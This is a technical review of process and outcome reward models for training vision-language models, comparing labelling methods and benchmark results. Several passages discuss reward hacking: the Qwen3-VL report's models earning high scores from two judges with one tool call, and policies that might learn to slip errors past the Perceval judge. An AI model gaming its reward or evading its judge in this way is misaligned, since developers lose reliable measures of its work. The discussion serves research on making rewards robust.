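Monte Carlo labels also depend on which model completes the solutions. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on VisualPRM400K and compared its predictions with the success rate of a small model, InternVL2.5-2B. The predictions were too high on average, especially on the harder of two tests. This makes sense if the labels estimate the chance of success, because a weaker model more often fails to finish a solution that started well, but whether a step is correct doesn't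 depend on which model continues from it.

### A matched comparison with outcome labels

Despite their noise, the step labels were useful. Wang, Gao and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on nearly the same data by merging each solution into a single step with a single label. They then used both reward models for Best-of-N selection. They also tried majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The table shows average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks:

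| Policy and method of choice | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, majority vote | 32.8% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, outcome reward model | 32.8% | 39.7% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, process reward model | 32.8% | 41.2% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, majority vote | 29.5% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, outcome reward model | 29.5% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 38.2% |
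| MiniCPM-V2.6, process reward model | 29.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% | 40.4% |

With InternVL2.5-8B, the process model led the outcome model by 1.5 points at Best-of-8 and by 4.3 points at Best-of-128, by which point the outcome model had stopped benefiting from more candidates. Adding candidates raises the chance that one of them is right, but also the chance that the reward model scores a wrong one highest.

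With MiniCPM-V2.6, the gap rose from 1.7 points at 8 solutions to 2.9 at 32, then fell to 2.2 at 128, although the paper presents the growing gap as an advantage of process models. InternVL2.5 models also generated the training solutions, so the process model may be especially good at detecting their mistakes.

This comparison holds much more fixed than most of the caption comparisons do. The questions, images and solutions are the same, and all the labels ultimately come from answer keys. However, the process model got more information, because its labels summarize 16 extra attempts from every step, while an outcome label requires only one check against the answer key. Some of the process model's lead may come from those extra attempts, whether or not it learned where the errors were.

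How the step scores were combined also mattered. Picking the solution with the highest average score gave 41.1% at Best-of-8, compared with 40.4% for the highest minimum and 35.9% for the highest maximum. The maximum does badly because most solutions start with an easy step that scores close to 1. Wang, Gao and colleagues also trained a version to predict whether each step had raised or lowered the Monte Carlo score. That change is noisier than the score itself, since it is the difference between two noisy estimates, and this version reached only 37.4%.

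### VisualProcessBench: steps that people checked

To test whether reward models recognize true and false steps, rather than promising ones, one needs labels from people. Wang, Gao and colleagues collected them for VisualProcessBench, which contains 2,866 solutions by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B-Preview and InternVL2.5-78B. The questions come from five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Thirteen annotators with university training saw the image, the question and the right answer, and marked each of 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. (Neutral steps contain no reasoning or new information.)

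The work took 39 person-days at about $37 each, or roughly 5 cents per step. At that rate, human labels for the 2 million steps of VisualPRM400K would have cost just over $100,000.

All the errors are natural. Annotators marked every error instead of stopping at the first, because newer models sometimes notice a mistake and recover. In one example, a model had to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. It chose 54 and 32, although 52 and 43 have a larger sum. The annotators marked this choice as incorrect, the addition 54 + 32 = 86 as correct, and the final answer of 86 as incorrect.

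So the annotators accepted correct addition of the wrong numbers. Monte Carlo labelling would probably reject the same step, because few completions would go back and replace the numbers. The training and test labels therefore follow different conventions. Even a model that learned VisualPRM400K perfectly would lose points on VisualProcessBench.

The benchmark reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. The F1 for incorrect steps combines the share of flagged steps that are incorrect with the share of incorrect steps that the model flagged. The F1 for correct steps is calculated the same way. About 32% of the non-neutral steps are incorrect, so a model that approved every step would score 81 on correct steps, 0 on incorrect steps and about 41 overall.

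Untrained models often nearly do this. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but only 19.2 on incorrect ones, or 48.0 overall. VisualPRM, which has the same number of parameters, scored 62.0 overall, above GPT-4o's 60.3 and almost level with Gemini 2.0 Flash's 62.3. A model can evidently learn a good deal about whether steps are correct from labels that only measure the chance of success.

### VL-PRM300K: a judge reads the steps

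A strong model can also judge each step directly. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, September 2025) introduced VL-PRM300K, a dataset with 290,000 training solutions and 1.32 million steps. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, describing the image in one set of steps and reasoning about it in another. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the steps in order and stopped at the first error.

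Ong and colleagues also sampled 16 completions from every step to compare the two kinds of label. On solutions with an error, the labels agreed only about 20% of the time.

Much of this apparent evidence against Monte Carlo labels may be due to the multiple-choice format. More than two thirds of the solutions are for RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles with eight possible answers. A model that guesses has a $1-(7/8)^{16}\approx 88\%$ chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. If one success is enough to label a step correct, blind guessing would therefore get most steps labeled correct regardless of their content, which is a good reason not to use that rule on multiple-choice puzzles.

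The labels from o4-mini may be wrong. The model found an error in 97% of the usable RAVEN solutions, so either GPT-4.1 misdescribes almost every puzzle or o4-mini is too strict. Ong and colleagues don't report having people check the labels.

The training results are better evidence for the judge. Reward models trained on o4-mini's labels picked better solutions than those trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the result held with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, which random guessing would rarely reach. The Monte Carlo labels also shaped the dataset, because Ong and colleagues discarded about 13,000 solutions that o4-mini had fully approved but the Monte Carlo labels contradicted.

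### Errors of perception

About 86% of the errors that o4-mini found were errors of perception, such as the wrong shape or number of objects, and the other 14% were errors of reasoning. But RAVEN supplied 88% of all the errors. GPT-4.1 also described each image before reasoning about it, and o4-mini stopped at the first error, so it did not count any faulty reasoning that followed a mistake in the description.

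Perception errors were still the majority in all six sources. They made up about 83% of the errors outside RAVEN, ranging from 59% on ordinary photographs (VQAv2) to 96% on CLEVR-Math, which has simple arithmetic questions about computer-generated scenes. So a developer who checks only the logic of a solution will probably miss most of the errors.

Ong and colleagues tested the value of these labels by removing the solutions with perception errors from the training data. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks when the larger of their two reward models, with 7 billion parameters, picks the solution:

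| Policy | No reward model | Full data | Balanced data | Without perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.7% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0% | 63.5% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.8% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |

Without these examples, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two smaller policies and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for the larger ones. Ong and colleagues suggest that larger models misread images less often, which leaves fewer of these errors for a reward model to catch.

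The change also removed about two thirds of the training solutions. The smaller size alone can't explain the loss, because the balanced dataset is less than half the size of the full one and worked about as well. But the balanced dataset has about 66,000 solutions with an error, and removing the perception errors left only about 31,000. Part of the loss may therefore come from having fewer errors of any kind.

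*Grounding the Score* (2026) checks perception separately when the reward model is in use. Its method, EVPV, lists the visual facts that each step relies on and compares them with a structured description of the image. The step's score then depends partly on how well the two match. In the sales example, EVPV would check "The bar for May reaches 45" against the chart before evaluating the subtraction.

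### One score per solution or one per step

Ong and colleagues found something that seems to contradict VisualPRM. Their reward model learned from step labels, but it picked better solutions when it scored each complete solution once than when they averaged its step scores:

| Policy | One solution | Majority vote | Step scores averaged | Whole solution scored once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 53.5% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
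| Gemma 3 12B | 47.7% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.3% | 59.7% | 57.5% | 59.6% |

These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter reward model. Across both sizes, the paper gives the overall advantage of scoring once as 2 to 3 points. Averaging step scores was worse than a simple majority vote for all three policies, and with Gemma 3 27B, scoring once only matched the vote. Ong and colleagues also let the reward model choose among possible next steps while the policy was writing. That was often worse still, since the highest-scoring next step doesn't always lead to the best solution.

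The two studies actually compared different things:

| | Scores each step | Scores the solution once |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | Both studies | Ong and colleagues |
| Trained on whole-solution labels | Neither study | Wang, Gao and colleagues |

When Wang, Gao and colleagues compared a process model with an outcome model, they changed both the training labels and the scoring method. Ong and colleagues kept the same trained model and changed only the scoring method. Both results can be true if step labels are better for training but scoring works better when it considers the complete solution.

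But scoring once isn't always better. When Ong and colleagues tried both methods on VisualPRM, the average benchmark scores differed by about a point, with scoring once ahead for one policy and averaging ahead for the other three. This split is uncertain because two of the published averages don't match the benchmark scores beside them. Recalculating the averages from those scores puts scoring once ahead for three of the four policies.

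There are several plausible reasons why averaging hurt the VL-PRM300K models:

- **Missing context.** A model that scores step 2 can't see step 6, where the mistake in step 2 might become obvious.
- **Dilution.** Suppose a ten-step solution has one fatal error with a score of 0.1 and nine steps with scores of 0.95. Its average is 0.865, so it beats a correct solution whose steps all score 0.85.
- **Training that stops at the first error.** VisualPRM400K also labels the steps after an error, and they usually count as wrong unless the model recovers. One misreading can therefore pull down the rest of the solution. VL-PRM300K drops the steps after the first error, so the reward model gets no practice with them.

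Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the last of these on their own data. Training only up to the first wrong step lowered Best-of-8 accuracy from 41.1% to 40.6%, so this choice probably explains only a small part of the difference. Ong and colleagues instead blame the imbalance between correct and incorrect steps, which they think made the model accept too many incorrect steps. The benchmarks also differed, with Ong and colleagues using more abstract puzzles and VisualPRM's tests being mostly mathematical.

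### ViLBench: judges without step training

*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of scoring using models not specially trained as reward models. Seven vision-language models rated the steps of GPT-4o's solutions from 1 to 5. Outcome scoring used only the rating of the final step, while process scoring used the ratings of all the steps. Outcome scoring was ahead on four of five benchmarks, but only by 0.3 points on average. Process scoring was ahead by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs.

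The compromise of averaging the last two ratings did best on the two benchmarks where Tu and colleagues tried it, beating the final rating alone by 0.4 and 0.6 points. The last steps of a solution depend on most of what came before, so this average keeps some of the context without giving easy opening steps much weight. I would not base a theory on differences this small.

A larger difference appeared within MathVerse, a set of geometry and function problems. When most of the information was in the text, using reward models to choose among GPT-4o's answers raised its accuracy by about 3 points. When most of it was in the picture, the same reward models lowered accuracy by about 2 points, whether they scored steps or outcomes. If the reward models also misread the picture, scoring every step won't help much.

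Tu and colleagues then used six open models to select 600 questions on which process scoring had an advantage, and also called this test ViLBench. Process scoring beat outcome scoring by 3.0 points on solutions by GPT-4o, but there was no difference on solutions by o1. These results can't show that process scoring is better in general, because the questions were selected to favor it, and the models in the comparison were among the six used to select them.

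### Edited perception errors and natural ones

Ong and colleagues also built PerceptionProcessBench, which tests only perception. They started from PuzzleVQA, whose puzzles come with accurate descriptions of the images. GPT-4.1 rephrased the descriptions, then made one subtle change to each, such as a different colour, size, number or position. The test contains 1,000 correct perception steps and 1,000 incorrect ones. Its errors are injected, unlike the natural errors in VisualProcessBench.

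| Model | PerceptionProcessBench (edited errors) | VisualProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| Reward model, 3B | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Reward model, 7B | 70.3 | 58.6 |
| Either reward model, trained without perception errors | 33.3 | Not reported |

All scores are F1. The last row equals the score a model would get by approving every step in a test where half the steps are wrong. Without examples of misperception, the reward models apparently learned to accept any description of an image.

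The errors in VL-PRM300K are GPT-4.1's own mistakes, so the first column shows that training on natural errors can help a model spot errors introduced by editing. For the same reason, the reward models couldn't have learned to recognize an editor's style from their training data, although the POVID reward models in Apple's study seem to have done so.

The larger of the two reward models is better at finding GPT-4.1's edits in PerceptionProcessBench, while the smaller one is better at finding models' real mistakes in VisualProcessBench. The subject could matter as much as the source of the errors, because PerceptionProcessBench contains only descriptions of simple puzzles and VisualProcessBench contains whole solutions to mathematical and academic problems. The results therefore don't establish that edited errors make a misleading test. A fairer test would compare models' own wrong descriptions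 of the PuzzleVQA images with the edited ones. The accurate descriptions needed to check the models' descriptions already exist.

### Reward models in 2026

The latest version of *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a VisualProcessBench score of 69.2, the highest published among these models. Its comparison also includes Athena-PRM, which keeps only Monte Carlo labels that are consistent whether a weak or a strong model completes the solution.

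| Model | Macro F1 on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, without reward training | 42.5 |
| VisualPRM, tested again | 62.2 |
| Athena-PRM | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 |
| EVPV, from *Grounding the Score* | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | 69.2 |

The general models in this comparison are well behind today's best, so the results don't show how well a current frontier model would perform as a judge.

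VRPRM uses the Monte Carlo scores from VisualPRM400K more cautiously. A step counts as wrong if its score is 0.125 or less and as correct if its score is at least 0.75, and training ignores the labels in between. The misread sales chart, with one success in 16, would now count as an error. The miscounted boxes of apples would still not, because false steps that lead to the right answer get high scores.

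For the first stage of training, Kimi K2.6 was shown the reference answer and judged each solution. Its reasoning went into the data only if its verdicts agreed with the confident Monte Carlo labels. With up to three retries, 82.8% of the solutions whose steps were all labeled correct passed, compared with 46.8% of those with a step labeled wrong. Some failures were formatting problems, but the gap suggests that either many of the "wrong" labels are still mistaken or Kimi K2.6 misses many errors.

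VRPRM learns to write out its reasoning about the complete solution before it judges the steps. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for matching the labels. Without the written reasoning, its score fell from 69.2 to 65.5, so reasoning about the whole solution first can help a model judge individual steps. VRPRM's lead over VisualPRM can't be attributed to the labels alone, because VRPRM starts from a newer model with stronger reasoning.

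That newer model may also explain VRPRM's surprisingly large Best-of-8 gains. VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 36.9% to 43.0%, while VRPRM raised it to 58.7%. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, VRPRM raised accuracy from 35.1% to 72.9%. VRPRM may be solving many of the problems itself and picking the solution with the same answer. Chen, Yue and colleagues don't report how well the untrained Qwen model picks solutions, which would be the obvious control.

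BayesianPRM (Qiao et al., October 2026) treats the Monte Carlo score as an estimate of success instead of using it to judge whether a step is correct. It makes 20 predictions for each step and gives more weight to those likely to be reliable. It then shifts some weight towards the lower predictions to correct for a policy that is weaker than the model that produced the labels.

Selecting from 16 InternVL3-8B solutions per problem, BayesianPRM averaged 56.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% for a single solution. A standard process model trained on the same dataset averaged 55.0%, only 0.6 points higher than a majority vote, and scored lower than the vote on two of the four benchmarks. In VisualPRM's own tests with the older InternVL2.5-8B, the process model scored 2.4 points higher than the vote with 8 solutions per problem.

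## Training on marked errors or on final answers: Perceval and RC-DPO

Choosing among finished answers does not change the policy. To improve the policy's reasoning about images, developers usually use reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which requires no preference pairs. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final answers with an answer key. *HopChain* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise.

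The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each solution's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

$G$ is the number of solutions and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes every token of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Failed solutions act as negatives, and their errors are natural because the policy has just made them.

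Suppose the policy writes four solutions for the drawing of three boxes with four apples in each, and two of them end in 12, the correct answer. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for those two solutions and −1 for the others. One solution that ends in 12 is "There are four boxes. Each box holds three apples. 4 × 3 = 12." Training makes both of its false statements more likely. One of the failed solutions describes the drawing correctly but miscalculates, and training makes its true statements less likely. If all four solutions had ended in 12, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

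These misplaced pushes should partly average out, since true descriptions lead to correct answers more often than false ones do, but many errors survive. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked solutions to spatial questions and then trained it with GRPO. The resulting model averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven tests, a point higher than the original. According to AI judges, however, its reasoning contradicted its final answer in 26.1% of cases, and over a quarter of its statements about the image were wrong. In one solution, the model wrote that no paths were visible, then correctly answered that there was one.

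Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, saw the same thing develop during training. Accuracy rose while the reasoning became less consistent with the answers. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that checking only the final answer can't detect this.

### Perceval: marking the exact words

Perceval is a reward model that finds false statements about the image, so that training can treat those words differently from the rest. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, built it in four steps:

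1. They collected questions, mostly about finding small objects in large images, with some mathematics and general questions.
2. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times. Its errors are natural, and it is also the model that Perceval later helps to train.
3. A stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the answers step by step and marked the hallucinations.
4. Another copy of Qwen2.5-VL learned to produce the same marks.

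Perceval first reasons about each claim in an answer. It then outputs either a fixed sentence saying that the response is correct or a list of the wrong phrases, copied exactly. A program searches the answer for those phrases and sets $m_{i,t}=1$ for each token $t$ inside them and 0 for the others. Each token then gets its own advantage:

$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|.$$

The constant $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and Min and colleagues use 0.1. In the apple problem, the pushes look like this if Perceval makes no mistakes:

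| Statement | Final answer | Answer-only GRPO | With Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are four boxes" (false) | 12, correct | +1 | +0.9 |
| "There are three boxes" (true) | 12, correct | +1 | +1 |
| "There are three boxes" (true) | 14, wrong | −1 | −1 |
| "There are five boxes" (false) | 20, wrong | −1 | −1.1 |

The marks are a mild correction. A false statement in a successful solution still becomes more likely, though by 10% less, and a true statement in a failed one still becomes less likely. The benefit has to build up over many solutions. If the same false phrase appears once in a success and once in a failure, its two advantages cancel under plain GRPO but add up to −0.2 with Perceval. When every solution succeeds, $A_i$ is zero and the marks have no effect.

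Min and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with and without Perceval. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | 3B: untrained | Answer-only | Perceval | 7B: untrained | Answer-only | Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects) | 60.7 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 62.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK | 46.9 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar | 52.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
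| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 41.7 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 43.0 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 63.4 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 21.4 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista | 61.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Perceval raised scores on seven of the eight benchmarks at each model size, by an average of 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. Training on final answers alone had already added 4.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. V* has only 191 questions, so Perceval's gains there amount to six more correct answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one.

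The improvement on MathVision is more surprising, because training used Perceval only for perception questions and used plain GRPO for mathematics. Min and colleagues think that better perception carried over to diagrams. That is plausible, but the scores seem to come from a subset of 304 problems, in which case each gain amounts to nine more correct answers.

The results also depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$, the smaller model did worse than with answer-only training on three of the four benchmarks, including V* (78.5 against 80.1). Min and colleagues attribute this to the harmless words inside the marked phrases. They apparently chose $\alpha=0.1$ based on its scores on these same benchmarks, so the main results are probably somewhat inflated.

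The experiments also omit a run that would isolate the effect of granularity, in which Perceval lowers the advantage of the whole answer whenever it finds an error. Without that run, it is unclear whether the gain comes from locating the errors or simply from adding a second judge trained on a stronger model's labels.

Perceval can also help after training. When it finds an error, a program cuts the answer off just before the wrong phrase and the policy continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, the 3B model scored 89.5% on V* this way, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers.

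### TLDR: token labels from edited captions

Perceval depends on a strong model to find natural errors. An earlier reward model, TLDR, learned instead from errors deliberately written into captions. When an editor changes "book" to "remote", a program can compare the two captions and label "remote" as wrong and every other word as right, so the tokens need no further annotation.

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a text-only Llama model to make eight kinds of small edits to captions, such as a wrong colour, count or position. A second prompt was used to check that each edit changed the meaning as intended. Llama had also assembled most of the 120,000 or so original captions from human answers to short questions, so some may already have contained errors. *TLDR* nevertheless treats the originals as entirely correct, on the grounds that people wrote them.

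TLDR labelled 98.6% to 98.9% of tokens correctly, depending on the base model. However, more than 95% of the tokens are correct, so a model that approved all of them would also score above 95%. A better test is judging whether a whole caption contains an error. TLDR was right 83.1% of the time with the smaller base model and 88.2% with the larger one, compared with 81.1% and 86.7% for reward models trained with one label per caption. Both kinds of model used the same captions and training settings, so this is good evidence that token labels help a reward model, though only by about two points.

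All those test captions contained edits rather than natural errors. People also checked TLDR on 100 captions that other models had written unaided, and found a false-negative rate of 8.7% to 10.5% per sentence. *TLDR* calls correct tokens "positive", so the false negatives are presumably correct sentences that the model wrongly flagged. The check therefore doesn't establish how many natural errors the model missed. Fu and colleagues used TLDR to help people and models correct captions, but didn't use its scores as rewards for training a policy.

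### RC-DPO: the same answer after a damaged chain

DPO can also be adapted to reasoning. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a chain of reasoning before their answer. They trained one version with OPA-DPO, where the two responses in each pair differ in both the chain and the answer, and another on pairs where only the answers differ. Both versions invented objects at about the same rate, which suggests that models trained with ordinary DPO learn mostly from the answers. The chains contained more hallucinations than the answers.

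Their method, RC-DPO, first fine-tunes the model to write its reasoning in numbered steps, then builds pairs from its own output.

The chosen chain comes from a tree search. Starting from the question, the model proposes up to three next steps at each point and completes the promising ones. Qwen3-VL scores each completed solution 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means no hallucinations. These scores guide the search, and after 30 rounds the program keeps the best solution. According to the paper, Qwen3-VL also checks the logic and the final answer, but the published prompt covers only hallucinations.

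To build the rejected chain, the model first writes an ordinary solution. A program then measures the attention from each word of the reasoning to the image and deletes the 20% of words with the highest attention, leaving the image unchanged. "The image shows a brown dog asleep on a sofa" might become "The image shows a brown asleep on a".

Such a chain counts as an injected error because it is deliberately damaged using a rule. It is unusual, though, because deleting words mostly leaves gaps rather than false statements. It may also contain natural errors, since nobody checks the original solution first.

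RC-DPO adds a second loss to ordinary DPO. With $a_w$ for the chosen answer, $c_w$ and $c_l$ for the chosen and rejected chains, and $\Delta$ for the change in log-probability since training began, it is

$$L_{\text{RC}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(a_w|x,c_w)-\beta\,\Delta(a_w|x,c_l)\big).$$

This is mDPO's image-side loss with the chain in place of the image. It trains the model to make the same answer more likely after the good chain than after the damaged one. Here too, $Z$ doesn't cancel, and the model can take a shortcut by recognizing the damaged chain from its broken grammar. The loss is also computed only on the words of the answer. The chain's words are trained by the ordinary DPO part, where the rejected chain is garbled text that the model would rarely write.

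Even so, hallucination fell in all four of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning models that Kong and colleagues tested:

| Model | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object: untrained | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO | AMBER coverage: untrained | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 21.7% | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7% | 30.3% | 18.7% | 58.3% | 56.8% |
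| OpenVLThinker | 31.7% | 27.0% | 24.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

RC-DPO outperformed OPA-DPO on every model, but coverage fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points, so some of the improvement comes from describing less. On MMHal-Bench, the share of MM-Eureka's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 54% to 41%. The score on VMCBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, rose slightly from 80.9 to 81.6.

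Removing the second loss, the tree search or the word deletion made the results worse, and removing the loss hurt most. A deletion rate of 20% worked best. Kong and colleagues suggest that deleting less makes the negative too weak and deleting more destroys its structure. They didn't try chains with false statements in place of the gaps, so we can't tell from the experiments whether deleting words works better than writing in an error. The method also treats each chain as a whole, without marking which step went wrong.

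### Step scores during training

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, compared step scores with an answer key more directly. They trained a 38-billion-parameter judge on 200,000 solutions, half with Monte Carlo labels and half with labels from GPT-4o. The policy, a fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 solutions per question. They used the judge's scores to pick the chosen and rejected solutions for DPO pairs, with the final answer's score counting for 80% and the average step score for 20%.

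For comparison, they also made pairs with the answer key alone and with the judge's score for the final answer alone. They then repeated part of the experiment with GRPO:

| Training | Source of the reward | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
| DPO | Judge, final answer only | 53.1 | 57.3 | 69.7 |
| DPO | Answer key | 53.5 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
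| DPO | Judge, steps and answer | 54.7 | 58.9 | 71.7 |
| GRPO | Answer key | 54.3 | 57.9 | 71.4 |
| GRPO | Judge | 56.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 |

Training with step scores outperformed training with the answer key by an average of 1.2 points under DPO and 1.8 under GRPO. In the DPO runs, the policy still received only one label per pair, which did not identify the wrong step. As in RLAIF-V, the finer judgments helped by improving the choice of preferred response.

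The judge is also much larger than the policy and learned partly from GPT-4o, so it may add knowledge that answer keys don't contain. An obvious next test is to combine the step scores with the answer key, because the key is more reliable than the judge on final answers.

Training on final answers made the reasoning longer with each round of DPO. With step scores, the reasoning got shorter at first and then slowly longer, so the better results evidently didn't come from longer reasoning.

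### When the judge is wrong

The main argument for answer-only rewards is that a program can check a final answer, while a learned judge makes mistakes that the policy may learn to exploit. Chen and colleagues' judge agreed with the labels on 87.3% of steps from questions it hadn't seen. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge every step of a five-step solution correctly only about half the time. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o rated steps as good, neutral or bad, and a neutral step counted as correct only if the solution's final answer was correct.

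In their DPO experiments, replacing the answer key with the judge's opinion of the final answer lowered the average score by about half a point, and adding the step scores raised it by 1.7 points. So a judge that makes these mistakes can still be worth using. But the GRPO run lasted only 100 training steps, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Perceval's formula also limits the damage because $\alpha$ is at most 1, so no mark can turn a failure into a success. A policy therefore can't gain from exploiting Perceval's mistakes if its final answers get worse. It could still avoid marks by writing errors that Perceval doesn't detect, or by making fewer statements about the image.

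Min and colleagues looked for such exploitation by tracking the share of answers that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell and then levelled off, and they argue that it would have kept falling if the policy were learning to exploit the reward model. This is weak evidence, because the share could also level off if the policy had learned to make some errors that Perceval misses, and it might keep falling if the policy were really making fewer errors. An independent judge or a human check would settle whether the policy was exploiting Perceval. The improved benchmark accuracy is more reassuring, since those scores don't depend on Perceval.

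Results also depend on how the judge's scores enter the reward. When Kancheti and colleagues added scores for consistency and for correctly placed boxes around objects, the reasoning contradicted the answers less often, but accuracy fell. Multiplying the rewards made both consistency and accuracy worse. They instead set a minimum for each score and give that score more weight only while the policy is below the minimum.

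They also apply the judges' scores only to solutions with a correct answer. Otherwise the policy could score well with wrong answers backed by coherent reasoning and accurate descriptions. With these rules, the share of self-contradictory solutions fell from about a quarter to 1.7%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with plain GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues had less success. A reward for consistency made answers agree with the reasoning again, but when they also trained on questions with misleading captions, the policy risked collapsing onto shortcuts. Their judge was given only the text, so a solution that misdescribed the image could still earn the consistency reward.

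Giving a judge facts to check against can make it more reliable. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits reference answers into single facts and scores the policy's answers for faithfulness to the image, consistent reasoning and following instructions. This also did better than answer-only GRPO, with the largest gains on questions that require knowledge or visual reasoning.

### The rewards behind Qwen3-VL

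The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained one of the main open model families. After fine-tuning and distillation from stronger models, the developers used two rounds of reinforcement learning. The report describes no DPO stage or dataset of preference pairs.

The first round used about 30,000 questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and visual puzzles, where rules or a program can check the solution. The developers discarded questions that their strongest model failed in all 16 attempts. For each model they trained, they also discarded questions it already got right more than 90% of the time. Such questions would produce few useful advantages under GRPO, and probably also under the related algorithm they used.

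The second round adds open-ended tasks such as captioning. The developers use rules to check answers where possible, and judge models to compare the rest with a reference and score them for helpfulness, factual accuracy and style. Human preferences enter through a judge's scores instead of through pairs. The developers also included tasks that provoke the model's habitual mistakes, such as counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers and reading difficult clock faces. Like HII-DPO's masked photos, these tasks target natural errors, but they don't require building a rejected answer for each error.

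The report also describes models exploiting their rewards. For models that use tools to examine an image, one judge scored the final answer and another scored the reasoning between tool calls. In early experiments, the models learned to get high scores from both judges with a single tool call, however hard the task was. In response, the developers added a third reward that compares the number of calls with an estimate of how many the task needs.

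## Edited captions or the policy's own errors: a reward-model experiment of October 2026

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs, meaning the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tested whether this accuracy predicts how well a reward model picks among a policy's own answers, and also compared training on edited captions with training on the policy's own errors. Training on edited captions gave higher accuracy on one of the standard tests, but the reward model trained on the policy's own errors was better at choosing among captions.

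### Three tests with one verdict per pair

Of the 1,250 pairs in *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), 749 are about hallucination, 318 contain reasoning by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest are general requests. The hallucination pairs come from POVID, where GPT-4V injected the errors, and from RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, where the rejected answers are models' own. The published scores combine these three sources, so they don't show whether a judge is better at spotting injected errors or natural ones.

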